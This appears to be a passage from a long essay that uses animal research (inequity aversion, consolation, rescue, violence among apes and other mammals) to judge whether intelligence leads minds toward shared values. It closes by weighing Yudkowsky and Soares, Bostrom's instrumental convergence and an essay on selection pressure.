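Ritov, Völter and colleagues tested the two explanations on a much larger scale in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024). They asked for the original data from 30 suitable studies and obtained 23 datasets, which contained 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Most were primates or parrots, with a few crows and ravens. In every study, the animal could accept or refuse what it was offered. With the original data, they could classify every trial by the same rules and allow for differences between species, studies and individuals.

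They made three comparisons. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Do animals refuse more often when... | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a partner does better than they do? | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) |
| better food is on show, whoever gets it? | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) | 2.66 (0.74–10.22) |
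| a partner does better, compared with better food merely being on show? | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

If an animal would otherwise refuse 10% of offers, an odds ratio of 1.67 raises that to about 16%, and 1.29 raises it to about 13%. Only the effect of better food on show was statistically significant. The small rise when a partner did better could also come from disappointment, because those trials usually had better food on show too. The bottom row separates the two explanations, and its estimate for all species is almost zero.

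A finding of "no evidence" doesn't rule out an effect. The interval in the bottom row allows for an increase of up to 41% in the odds of refusing, and the capuchin figures come from only 30 monkeys in three studies, so a moderate effect in capuchins remains quite possible. Ritov and colleagues planned only the first comparison in advance. Missing data are a smaller worry, since only one of the seven studies whose data they couldn't obtain had reported inequity aversion.

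The more serious limit is that the reanalysis covers only one kind of task. It leaves out experiments in which animals choose between equal and unequal distributions or work together for food. It also leaves out all the studies of dogs, which usually measure how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up.

*A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (Brosnan, 2023), an earlier defence of the research, gives several reasons why studies might miss inequity aversion. Animals accept unequal gifts and seem to object only when they have worked for the food. A hungry animal may be unwilling to give up any food, and some "low-value" foods may be too good to refuse. The reanalysis addresses the first reason by including only trials in which the animal had to do something. Ritov and colleagues reply to the other two that hunger and food quality should also suppress disappointment, yet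 they still found an effect of disappointment.

Brosnan's list of *Articles*, which runs to August 2026, includes no paper presented as a reply to the reanalysis but does include new experiments. Martínez and colleagues (2026) let 27 chimpanzees trade tokens in their normal groups. The chimpanzees reacted negatively to doing worse than others when their own food was low in value, but they rarely rejected better food. They reacted more strongly when close companions were present. Petrova (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, describes an experiment in which monkeys accepted worse food than a partner's when the unequal treatment was only occasional. These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed, but on their own they don't show that the animals were comparing shares.

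The best new evidence for inequity aversion comes from *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025), which combined new trials with older data on the same task, for a total of nine bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would trade were about three times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got better food. A person handed over the better food, so disappointment with that person could explain the difference. The researchers therefore repeated Engelmann's experiment with six bonobos. When a machine gave out the food, the bonobos refused more often with a partner present, as inequity aversion predicts, but they didn't when a person gave it out.

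Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for the difference. Only three of the six bonobos were in the machine group, and the researchers had to change the machine and rerun those animals' sessions without a partner. The result is interesting but too fragile to outweigh the reanalysis.

### What the birds add, and why humans may be the exception

If inequity aversion had evolved separately in clever birds, that would be good evidence of a shared value. Crows and ravens traded less when a partner got better food, which at first seemed to show inequity aversion. But Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, point out that these birds traded even less when they saw the better food and had no partner. The four keas they tested, which are New Zealand parrots, kept trading regardless of what their partners received.

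Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019), in *Parrots do not show inequity aversion*, tested four more parrot species. Great green macaws traded less often when a partner received better food, but they traded about as rarely when the better food went into an empty compartment, so the first result alone doesn't show inequity aversion.

Krasheninnikova and colleagues suggest that parrots have little use for inequity aversion because they pair for life, and finding a new mate would be worse for them than putting up with an unfair one. This follows from Brosnan's proposal that inequity aversion helps animals notice and leave partners who take more than their share. *Social interdependencies* likewise reports that animals usually respond to unfair treatment by switching to another partner, and rarely by punishing the one they have. If Brosnan is right, inequity aversion should depend on how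 easily a species can change partners, which is part of its way of life.

The evidence from other tasks also does not track intelligence. In the studies that Oberliessen and Kalenscher list, rats regularly showed signs of inequity aversion when choosing between equal and unequal outcomes, while the results for chimpanzees, which most people would consider more intelligent, were mixed.

Humans do seem to compare shares. In every culture studied, some children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid getting less than someone else, and in tasks like the capuchin one, people react to a partner's better reward beyond any disappointment. Ritov and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other animals because humans depend on one another more, or because other animals lack the mental capacity to keep track of who got what. A defender of the shared-morality claim could use the second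 explanation to argue that fairness appears only above a certain level of intelligence. But chimpanzees seem able to compare what happened with what could have happened, which suggests that they lack the motive. And because humans are one lineage, they can't show whether fairness came from intelligence or from dependence on others.

Animals clearly have disappointment in common. It probably comes from the reward circuits that all vertebrates inherited, so monkeys and crows count as a single case of its evolution.

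### Consolation in ravens, elephants and voles

Consolation is friendly contact that a bystander offers to a distressed companion. Researchers usually study it by watching the loser in the minutes after a fight and comparing this with a similar period without one. Fraser and Bugnyar (2010), in *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, did this with 13 captive ravens and 152 fights. Bystanders were more likely to approach and preen the loser after a fight than at other times, particularly if the fight had been severe and the bystander and loser were close companions.

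The bystander might have been protecting itself, since the loser of a fight sometimes attacks a third party. But close companions did most of the consoling, and self-protection doesn't easily explain that because they should be at less risk. Contact that the *loser* sought did seem to serve a practical purpose, because the loser was then less likely to be attacked again. Observation can't establish what the bystanders wanted, but consolation is a reasonable interpretation.

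An experiment by Adriaense and colleagues (2019) provides some further support. They let a raven watch another bird that had been left with either the better or the worse of two foods. The watcher couldn't see the food, only the other bird's reaction. After watching a bird with the worse food, ravens were slower to approach a box that might or might not contain a reward, which researchers treat as a sign of a low mood. This is emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's mood. Contagion may be an ingredient of sympathy, but an animal can catch a bad mood without caring about the other animal. The experiment involved only eight ravens.

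Plotnik and de Waal (2014) watched 26 captive Asian elephants in Thailand. When one elephant became distressed, others touched it with their trunks and called to it more than they did in control periods. The researchers usually couldn't tell what had caused the distress, and they acknowledge that the other elephants may have been reacting to the same noise or smell and seeking reassurance for themselves.

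Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, avoided this problem with prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. They separated two cagemates and gave one of them mild electric shocks, which the other didn't witness. After they were reunited, the unharmed vole groomed its cagemate much more than after a separation without shocks. It didn't do this for strangers. Its stress hormones also rose to match its cagemate's, and it stopped the extra grooming when the researchers blocked oxytocin in a brain region that, in humans, is active when they see others in pain.

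The researchers also tested meadow voles, a closely related species that doesn't form lasting pairs, and saw no consoling behavior. The two species' breeding systems explain this difference better than intelligence does. The difference resembles the one between marmosets and capuchins in the food-giving experiments.

### Rescue in rats

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube by pushing the door. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to do this and then did it regularly, whereas few rats opened a tube that was empty or held a toy rat. Rats still freed their cagemates when a second tube held chocolate, and they usually left some of the chocolate for the freed cagemate.

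Rats may instead free a trapped companion because they want company. The original researchers tried to rule this out by releasing the trapped rat into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening the door. But those rats had already learned to open it when doing so brought contact. Silberberg and colleagues (2014) reversed the order, first testing rats when freeing a companion brought no contact. The rats became slower to open the door, then sped up once contact was possible. A wish for company may therefore explain some, perhaps most, of the rescuing.

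A later experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) suggests that rats free the kinds of rat they know, whatever their motive for opening the door. White rats freed unfamiliar white rats, but freed unfamiliar rats of a black-and-white strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. White rats raised from birth with the other strain helped that strain and didn't help unfamiliar white rats.

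### How many origins sympathy has

Consolation and rescue appear in many species, but these examples probably represent only two independent cases, mammals and ravens. Elephants, voles, rats and apes are all mammals, and they inherited maternal care from a common ancestor. A mother that ignored a distressed infant would leave few descendants, so that ancestor probably already had some response to distress.

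Consolation itself may have evolved several times in mammals. Prairie voles console and meadow voles don't, so it must have appeared or disappeared at least once among voles. But each lineage that evolved it would have started with an old response to infants and extended it to others, which is much easier than evolving such a response from nothing.

Birds and mammals inherited related bonding hormones but probably evolved parental care separately, along with a response to distressed young. Edgar and colleagues (2011) found that hens' heart rates rose when their chicks received harmless puffs of air. A follow-up the next year found no such response to familiar adult hens. If ravens extended this response from offspring to adult companions, they did so independently of any mammal. The evidence that ravens respond to companions this way comes mainly from one captive group of 13 birds and a mood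 experiment with eight.

The comparison with less clever relatives also counts against the shared-morality claim. Hens and ravens differ as the claim would predict, but they also differ in way of life, since ravens form long partnerships and hens don't. Among mammals, voles and rats show some of the clearest responses to distress, though neither is among the cleverest. Rescue doesn't require a large brain. When Nowbahari and colleagues (2009) tied ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand, their nestmates dug away the sand and bit at the thread. The ants didn't help ants from other colonies. Nobody has shown consolation or rescue in octopuses, which would be the most independent case.

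### Is empathy an accident?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that human kindness depended on particular details of how our brains evolved. Their broader point is that people shouldn't expect AI systems to become kind as they become more capable, but this part of their argument is about primates.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about where sympathy came from. Our ancestors lived in groups full of alliances and betrayals, so they benefited from predicting one another. Brains are very hard to predict from the outside, but each ancestor had a brain much like the others' and could use it as a model by pretending to have their knowledge and wants. Evolution didn't fully separate this pretending from our ancestors' own feelings, so when we see someone drop a rock on their toe, we imagine the pain and wince. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, that wince "isn't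 a necessary feature of minds", and much of what we value in people grew out of it.

They use the word "accident", which could mean either that minds without empathy are possible or that empathy was unlikely to evolve. The first meaning is close to the possibility claim, and evidence from animals could not refute it, but such evidence can test the second. If empathy was a fluke in the primate lineage, other lineages should mostly lack it. If it came from a shortcut that works for any animal whose companions have brains like its own, it should appear in many social species.

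The evidence favours the shortcut over the fluke, since voles and rats aren't primates and ravens aren't even mammals. The peephole experiment suggested that ravens also use something like the shortcut when they think about rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for some of this when they say the real story may have roots "far before primates".

Other findings don't fit so well with their claim that feeling for others began as a side effect of predicting them. If it did, it should be most common in animals that are good at predicting others. But rats and voles, which are not known for complex social strategies, respond to each other's distress. Their responses look more like an extension of parental care, so the feeling may have come before the prediction. The shortcut could have built on it later, for example by allowing apes to respond to needs they had to work out.

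Having a similar brain also doesn't determine who receives sympathy. Prairie voles all have similar brains, but they groom only voles they know. The rats that grew up with another strain helped that strain and ignored rats more like themselves. If animals do model others on themselves, familiarity is a large part of what determines when this leads them to act.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect kindness to depend on such details. They imagine aliens whose kinship instincts track exactly how closely two individuals are related, and who therefore never develop general goodwill. They also think that concern for all feeling creatures needed further accidents of human culture, including religious ones. They wouldn't be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. The animal evidence doesn't count against this view. Sympathy for familiar companions has probably evolved at least twice, but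 neither the voles nor the rats showed it to everyone.

### Telling a shared value from a shared behaviour

Two species can do the same thing for different reasons, as the two jays did when they hid the nut. To find out what an animal wants, researchers have to change what the act achieves and see whether the animal still does it.

| What the animal does | What it might want | What else it might want | How to tell |
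|---|---|---|---|
| A monkey refuses cucumber | An equal share | A grape | Put the grape in an empty cage |
| A rat opens a tube | Its companion's release | Company | Release the companion out of reach |
| A raven preens the loser of a fight | To calm the loser | To avoid being attacked next | See whether it favours friends or likely attackers |
| A capuchin shares food | To feed a hungry partner | To keep up an exchange of favours | Feed the partner first |

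*Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?* reports that seeing a partner eat beforehand has a small and unreliable effect, if any, on how much a capuchin shares. Capuchins consistently share more with those that have shared with them. They seem to be responding mainly to past favours, though the sharing alone could be mistaken for concern for the hungry.

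*When given the opportunity, chimpanzees maximize personal gain* (2013) describes eight pairs of chimpanzees that could improve their own rewards in an inequity test. A chimpanzee that wanted equality should have used this option mainly when its partner was doing better. Instead, the chimpanzees used it to get the best food they could.

Some cases remain unclear even after a good experiment. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2016) gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats then rarely freed a trapped companion, though they still opened a container of chocolate. This suggests that rats help because a companion's distress upsets them. They might help only to feel better, which would make the rescue an instrumental goal. But their being upset doesn't prove this, since people also find others' suffering unpleasant, and we don't usually take that as proof that their sympathy is false. A rat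 doesn't value its companion's welfare for its own sake if it would be satisfied once it stopped noticing the distress, even with the companion still trapped. The drug experiment can't show whether the rat would be satisfied.

Conversely, animals that behave differently may still have similar values. Dogs generally accept worse food than a partner gets, so in an accept/reject task they would seem not to mind. But Brosnan reports that they afterwards spend less time with both the experimenter and the other dog. Elephants, with their trunks, and ravens, with their beaks, can also comfort companions in quite different ways, and an observer who looked for only one of these would miss the other.

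A recent experiment with chimpanzees suggests a value somewhere between selfishness and fairness. At a sanctuary in Uganda, each chimpanzee could pull a rope to take a tray of pineapple from another. When nobody was eating from the tray, all of them pulled the rope every time. According to Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026), they held back more often when the other chimpanzee was a friend. Agencia SINC's *Los chimpancés roban menos comida a sus amigos que al resto*, a Spanish-language account of the same research, adds that chimpanzees seem to expect special treatment from their closest companions in return.

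Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose that human fairness grew out of such expectations, which our ancestors first had of particular companions and later of wider groups. If so, other apes may have the beginnings of fairness but not fairness itself. However, the difference between 61% and 70% is modest, and even friends lost their pineapple more than half the time.

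## Whether self-preservation, rank and violence recur

Clever animals may share less admirable motives even if they don't share a sense of fairness. They protect themselves, compete for food and rank, deceive one another and sometimes kill. These motives would support the claim that intelligence brings values together only if they are less common in simpler animals.

### Four motives with and without a large brain

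Finn, Tregenza and Norman reported in 2009 that veined octopuses in Indonesia carry halved coconut shells across the open seabed and later assemble them into a shelter. The shells are awkward to carry and give little protection on the way, but the octopus carries them to be safer later. But hermit crabs also carry their shelters, and bacteria swim away from harmful chemicals although they have no neurons.

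In a well-documented case of control over resources, the Ngogo chimpanzees of Kibale National Park in Uganda killed members of neighbouring groups and expanded their territory. According to Live Science's *A decade-long chimp war ended in a baby boom for the victors*, the females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's risk of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. ASU News' *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025) adds that fruit didn't become more abundant in the old part of the territory, so more food there can't explain the change. This is a before-and-after comparison of a single community, but it suggests that the extra land was very valuable. Owl limpets, a kind of sea snail, also hold territory. Each defends a patch of algae on a rock by shoving other limpets off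 it.

The Ngogo chimpanzees also compete for rank. In 2015 a male called Jackson deposed the alpha male. Aaron Sandel, who leads research on the community, told National Geographic that changes in rank can make males more aggressive (*Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'*). Hens have a pecking order too, and paper wasps that start a nest together fight over which will lay most of the eggs.

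Brown, Garwood and Williamson (2012) described deception by male mourning cuttlefish, which court a female with one side of the body while showing a rival male the markings of a female on the other. The pair look like two females to the rival, so he has less reason to interfere. Some orchids also deceive male wasps, which try to mate with the flowers and carry off the pollen.

Since these behaviours occur in limpets, wasps and even plants, intelligence can't have produced them. But it changes how an animal carries them out, and it might strengthen or weaken the motives behind them. Comparing two closely related species of similar intelligence is one way to see how much other factors matter.

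### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated about two million years ago, according to the University of Minnesota's *Belligerent bonobos*. Both live in communities with many males and females, and neither is clearly more intelligent than the other. If intelligence largely determined how apes treat one another, the two species should behave similarly.

Chimpanzees and bonobos differ most in killing. Records from 18 chimpanzee communities over five decades include 152 killings that researchers saw, inferred or suspected. Two-thirds were attacks on members of other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. Records from four bonobo communities include one suspected killing. Researchers have watched far fewer bonobos, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

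Chimpanzees sometimes kill companions as well as strangers. The Ngogo community, which had 150 to 200 members, began to divide in 2015 and had split into a Western and a Central group by 2018. University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) reports that by 2024 the Western group had killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group. Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) puts the total at 28 after further deaths. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives the Central group's death rate from these attacks as about 3,376 per 100,000 a year, more than 30 times the median for other chimpanzee populations.

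Some of the attackers had groomed and patrolled with their victims for years. Rats and voles help only those they know, but at Ngogo long familiarity didn't protect a chimpanzee that had ended up in the other group. Sandel and his colleagues think changes in relationships may have been enough to cause the violence. Michael Wilson, a primatologist who wasn't involved in the study, asked what had changed the relationships and suggested competition for food or territory. Sandel suspects food wasn't short. He cautions against calling the conflict a civil war, as many headlines did.

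Male bonobos fight each other surprisingly often. For *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024), Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues followed individual males one at a time, 12 bonobos in three communities and 14 chimpanzees in two. The table shows their counts converted to aggressive acts per 100 hours of observation.

| Who attacked whom | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
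|---|---|---|
| The observed male attacked a male | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| A male attacked the observed male | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| The observed male attacked a female | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| A female attacked the observed male | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 25.5 | 8.9 |

Male bonobos were involved in aggression 2.8 times as often as male chimpanzees, and the ratio was about the same for physical contact alone. Most of the aggression was minor, such as charges and chases. In both species, males that made more physical attacks also mated more often with females that appeared fertile.

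Mouginot and colleagues explain the difference with the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model in biology. Two animals compete for something worth V. Hawks fight, and Doves give way to Hawks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C through injury, so the average gain is (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each. If C is larger than V, the population settles where a fraction V/C of animals play Hawk, because both strategies then do equally well, and doubling C halves that fraction.

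Chimpanzee males may fight less often than bonobo males because their opponents can recruit allies, which makes fights more dangerous. Male coalitions carried out 13% of the chimpanzee males' attacks but only 1% of the bonobo males'. If this explanation is right, the number of fights is a poor measure of how violent a species is.

*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups. It found no overall difference between the species in how often individuals were aggressive. Chimpanzee males were more aggressive than chimpanzee females, and bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did. Aggression also varied a great deal between groups of the same species. Zoo groups have no hostile neighbours and plenty of food, so these results aren't evidence about lethal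 raids.

Two field reports from the past 14 months complicate the picture. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) describes several females violently attacking a male of their own group. Most of the group was present, and even some of his close maternal relatives didn't help him. The females may have been responding to a threat to an infant, according to Live Science's *A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet*.

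The other report, *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026), describes the death of an infant after four females and a male from one community attacked a mother from another. Shortly after the attack, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying the mother's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's brother handled the infant roughly and dropped her. The siblings' mother, Chapman, then took the infant and held her to the nipple, though Chapman may have had no milk. The infant died the next day. Nobody had attacked her directly, and Gareta García and colleagues think her death was a by-product of the fight. It is the first documented infant death of this kind in bonobos, but it isn't a clear case of infanticide.

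Brian Hare, who helped develop the self-domestication hypothesis, conceded to The New York Times (2024) that parts of it need refinement, but maintained that "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." That still seems to broadly describe what researchers have seen, although it no longer follows that bonobos are peaceful.

#### Coercion and strangers

Male chimpanzees often use aggression to control females and obtain matings, while male bonobos rarely do. The difference may depend more on whether females can stop them than on what males want. Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* points out that male bonobos are larger than females and physically able to force matings. But females band together, and 85% of their coalitions target males. Females won 1,099 of 1,786 conflicts with males, according to Scimex's *Bonobos may be forming girl gangs to get power over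 males*. A male bonobo raised among chimpanzees might well behave like a chimpanzee, though nobody has tested this.

The species also treat strangers differently. Chimpanzee communities are mostly hostile to each other, while neighbouring bonobo communities often spend days together, groom one another and share food. Popular Science's *Wild bonobos show surprising signs of cooperation between groups* describes two years of such contact between two communities with 31 adults. In captivity, bonobos are also better than chimpanzees at cooperating to get food that one animal could monopolise. However, *The founder sociality hypothesis* notes that chimpanzees do nearly as well when researchers pair those that tolerate each other, which suggests that the species differ in tolerance, not in how well they understand the task.

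Bryon and colleagues list several ecological explanations for the contrast. Bonobos have more evenly distributed food, face fewer predators and don't share their forests with gorillas, so females can stay together and form alliances. These explanations are plausible but hard to test with only two species. It is clearer that two apes of similar intelligence, with a recent common ancestor, can differ greatly in whom they kill, coerce and tolerate. That counts against the shared-values claim, at least for these values at this level of intelligence. Males of both species still compete for rank and mates, a motive common among much less intelligent mammals.

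### Lethal violence across mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected information on more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. They counted every killing by a member of the same species, including infanticide and cannibalism, along with some deaths from abandonment and accidental injury. Almost 40% of the species had at least one such death on record. On average, after allowing for how closely the species are related, these deaths made up 0.30% of all deaths.

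Related species tended to have similar rates of lethal violence, though with many exceptions, including chimpanzees and bonobos. Rates were higher in social species than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in non-territorial ones. Gómez and colleagues inferred from the human position on the family tree that other humans should cause about 2% of human deaths, close to the 1.8% they inferred for the ancestral ape. Rates in prehistoric bands and tribes roughly matched this prediction, while those in later chiefdoms were higher and those in state societies were lower. Human intelligence probably changed little over that period, so differences in political organisation better explain the changes in violence.

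Gómez and colleagues didn't test brain size, so their results can't rule out some effect of intelligence, but the extremes don't suggest one. Killing was uncommon in whales. The highest rate was in meerkats, small mongooses not known for their intelligence, with more than 19% of deaths caused by other meerkats (Why Evolution Is True, *The evolutionary level of human violence*, 2016). Meerkats also breed cooperatively. Shared childcare may encourage generosity in some species, but a dominant female meerkat, who relies on others to help raise her pups, often kills theirs because rival litters would compete for the same help.

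The figure for whales may be low partly because people rarely see a whale or dolphin die. Patterson and colleagues (1998) examined eight young bottlenose dolphins found dead in north-east Scotland and concluded that other bottlenose dolphins had killed five of them. A likely explanation is that a female who loses her calf becomes fertile again sooner, which benefits a male who isn't the father. Towers and colleagues (2018) watched a male killer whale, helped by his mother, kill a newborn from another family.

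Male dolphins also coerce females. In Shark Bay, Australia, Connor, Smolker and Richards (1992) described pairs and trios of males that herd a female, sometimes for weeks, and threaten or strike her if she tries to leave. These groups join others to steal females from rivals. The alliances strongly resemble chimpanzee coalitions, and keeping track of allies at two levels probably takes some intelligence. But male lions also form coalitions and kill cubs, and male ducks and water striders force matings. Gareta García and colleagues list infanticide in langurs, baboons, capuchins, gorillas and many other primates. Male infanticide generally accompanies competition for mates. One explanation for its absence in bonobos is that females are receptive for such long periods that males cannot tell which infants are theirs.

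Scientific American's *Why chimpanzees kill* quotes Wilson as saying that nobody knows whether humans and chimpanzees inherited lethal aggression from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Until this is known, the two should count as one case. Dolphin coalitions are more likely to have evolved separately, since the ancestor dolphins share with apes was probably a small mammal with no such alliances.

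### Clever animals that live mostly alone

Octopuses and orangutans are clever without much group life, so they can help to separate its effects from those of intelligence.

Octopuses eat one another. Hanlon and Forsythe (2008) watched a female day octopus in Palau mate repeatedly with a smaller male, then kill him and spend two days eating him in her den. Cannibalism is common enough in captivity to be a problem for anyone trying to farm them. Parents don't care for their young after the eggs hatch, and in many species the hatchlings drift away in the plankton. A female common octopus can lay more than 100,000 eggs, so most of her young will die whatever she does. Cuttlefish and octopuses can remember, learn and wait for better food, but an animal that lives this way would gain nothing from caring about a companion.

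Octopuses are somewhat less solitary than they are usually described. At a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, where many gloomy octopuses live close together, Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Lawrence (2016) found that an octopus that turned dark and stood tall was likely to approach or resist another, while a paler one was likely to retreat. Larger Pacific striped octopuses sometimes share a den for several days while mating. Day octopuses hunt alongside fish, and Sampaio and colleagues (2024) found that the fish influence where the group goes while the octopus largely decides when it moves. The octopus also hits some of the fish, particularly those that wait for prey without searching. These are cases of signalling and of joint hunting for mutual gain, and none of them requires an octopus to care what happens to its partner.

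Adult orangutans also spend much of their time alone, probably because scattered fruit can't feed a large group. Yet an orangutan mother looks after each infant for six years or more, which an octopus never does. The difference exists because orangutans inherited maternal care from early mammals. Males also make loud calls that carry through the forest. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013) found that males call in the direction they will travel the next day, and that others adjust their movements accordingly.

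Male orangutans often force females to mate, and Gareta García and colleagues include orangutans among the primates with reported infanticide. But researchers have seen nothing like a chimpanzee raid among orangutans. When Marzec and colleagues (2016) reported a fatal attack by one female orangutan on another, with a male's help, it was the first known case of its kind. Coalitional killing seems to depend on living in a group, much as consolation depends on having companions, so intelligent animals with little group life show little of either.

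Neither animal is a perfect test. Orangutans descend from apes that may have been more social, so they could have inherited mental abilities that evolved in groups. Octopuses avoid that problem, but they are short-lived and differ from vertebrates in so many other ways that no single difference can explain their behaviour.

### Instrumental convergence and natural selection

Self-protection and control of resources are both on Bostrom's list of means that would help with almost any final goal. Their recurrence in animals does not confirm instrumental convergence, for two reasons.

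Instrumental convergence is about minds with different final goals, but natural selection favored the same outcome in every animal, which was leaving more surviving descendants. A limpet and a chimpanzee both defend food because their ancestors reproduced more when they did. We would expect roughly the same behavior if both had been built to serve a single goal, so the similarity can't show that different goals lead to the same means.

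Another assumption of instrumental convergence is that a mind seeks survival because it can see what survival is good for. Most animals seem to avoid danger without any such reasoning. Octopus mothers usually die once their eggs hatch, and in many species they stop eating while they brood. Wodinsky (1977) removed the optic glands, a pair of small hormone-producing organs, from brooding females. The females abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived considerably longer. The operation changed their interest in staying alive, presumably without affecting their intelligence.

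The rest of Bostrom's list is a better test, because natural selection didn't give every animal a drive toward those goals. A few tool-using species pursue better technology, usually for a particular job such as reaching a grub. Some clever animals explore and play a great deal, which may improve their thinking, but they seem to do it for fun. No animal is known to try to preserve its present goals. The goals that recur widely are therefore the ones that bacteria also pursue, while those that would require foresight are rare or missing.

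The animal record gives little evidence for or against instrumental convergence, even though animals often fight over territory. The thesis may apply only to minds that can plan much further ahead than any ape or crow, and Bostrom was writing about such minds. A jay that stores food in a room where it expects to go hungry is acting for a future need, which is a small step towards that kind of planning.

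### Whether intelligence itself becomes the goal

A bolder argument uses natural selection to predict what very capable minds will want. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that builds on the philosopher Nick Land's work, accepts the possibility claim and rejects the shared-morality claim. It argues for a version of the shared-values claim in which the common value is intelligence itself.

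The argument starts from the observation that evolution turns means into ends. Food and status helped our ancestors to reproduce, and people now want both for their own sake. A claw or a shell is useful only in some surroundings, but intelligence is useful nearly everywhere because it improves an animal's other means. According to this argument, if selection keeps turning useful means into ends, it should eventually do the same with intelligence, the most useful of them. Minds that value greater intelligence for its own sake would then outcompete minds that treat it as a tool.

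The essay also claims that narrow goals take extra work to keep. A machine with the goal of making paperclips has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes, and a rival that doesn't have to do this might gain an advantage. Humans provide some further evidence, since curiosity and a desire for status probably evolved for local purposes but now lead people to build particle colliders and devote their lives to chess.

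The animal evidence fits the first step well, since animals do seem to want food, safety and perhaps rank for their own sake. The later steps have much less support. Clever lineages have existed for millions of years, but none is known to value intelligence as an end. Play and curiosity might count, but they are very different from wanting to become more intelligent. Major increases in neuron numbers have also been rare among birds and mammals, which is hard to reconcile with a general pressure toward greater intelligence.

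In the comments on the essay, one reader objects that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very clever ones. Bacteria are an even stronger example, since they have no brains and have outlasted almost everything that had one. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

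That reply seems too confident. Human trade has carried Argentine ants to several continents, where they flourish despite efforts to remove them, and bacteria have repeatedly evolved resistance to antibiotics. The reply also narrows the original claim. If simple agents can persist indefinitely alongside clever ones, selection doesn't push minds in general toward valuing intelligence, but at most those competing in a contest that only intelligence can win.

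The essay's author might accept this, since the argument mainly concerns minds that can reflect on themselves and improve their own abilities. No animal can do that to any great extent, so ants and bacteria can't refute the prediction about such minds. But they remove much of the support that evolution seemed to give it. The author also admits that a single mind with a narrow goal might defeat all its rivals before selection had time to act, in which case the outcome would depend on which mind did so first.

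## How far the animal evidence should move a reader

Most of the animal findings suggest that helping is more closely tied to a species' way of life than to its intelligence. How far this should move a reader who began undecided is partly a matter of arithmetic, and without it a handful of species can look like much stronger evidence than they are. The figures for real animals below come from studies, and the other numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

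### Group life as a common cause

Group life could make clever animals more helpful to one another even if neither trait caused the other. An animal in a group has rivals to outwit, which might favour intelligence, and companions it depends on, which might favour helping. Group life would then be a confounder, a common cause of both traits. If a survey of many lineages found that the clever ones helped one another more, group life could therefore explain the result without the shared-morality claim.

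The table shows 200 invented lineages that fit this diagram.

| Way of life | Clever lineages | Clever lineages that help | Less clever lineages | Less clever lineages that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In groups | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Mostly alone | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

Clever and less clever lineages with the same way of life help equally often, so intelligence makes no difference here. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that it more than doubles the chance of helping.

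There is some good evidence that living in groups makes individual animals cleverer. In *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) review their work on wild Australian magpies, in which birds from larger groups did better on cognitive tests. But in *Smarter through group living?*, Smulders (2018) asks whether the birds differed in ability or in motivation. A more motivated bird might also need fewer attempts to pass a test.

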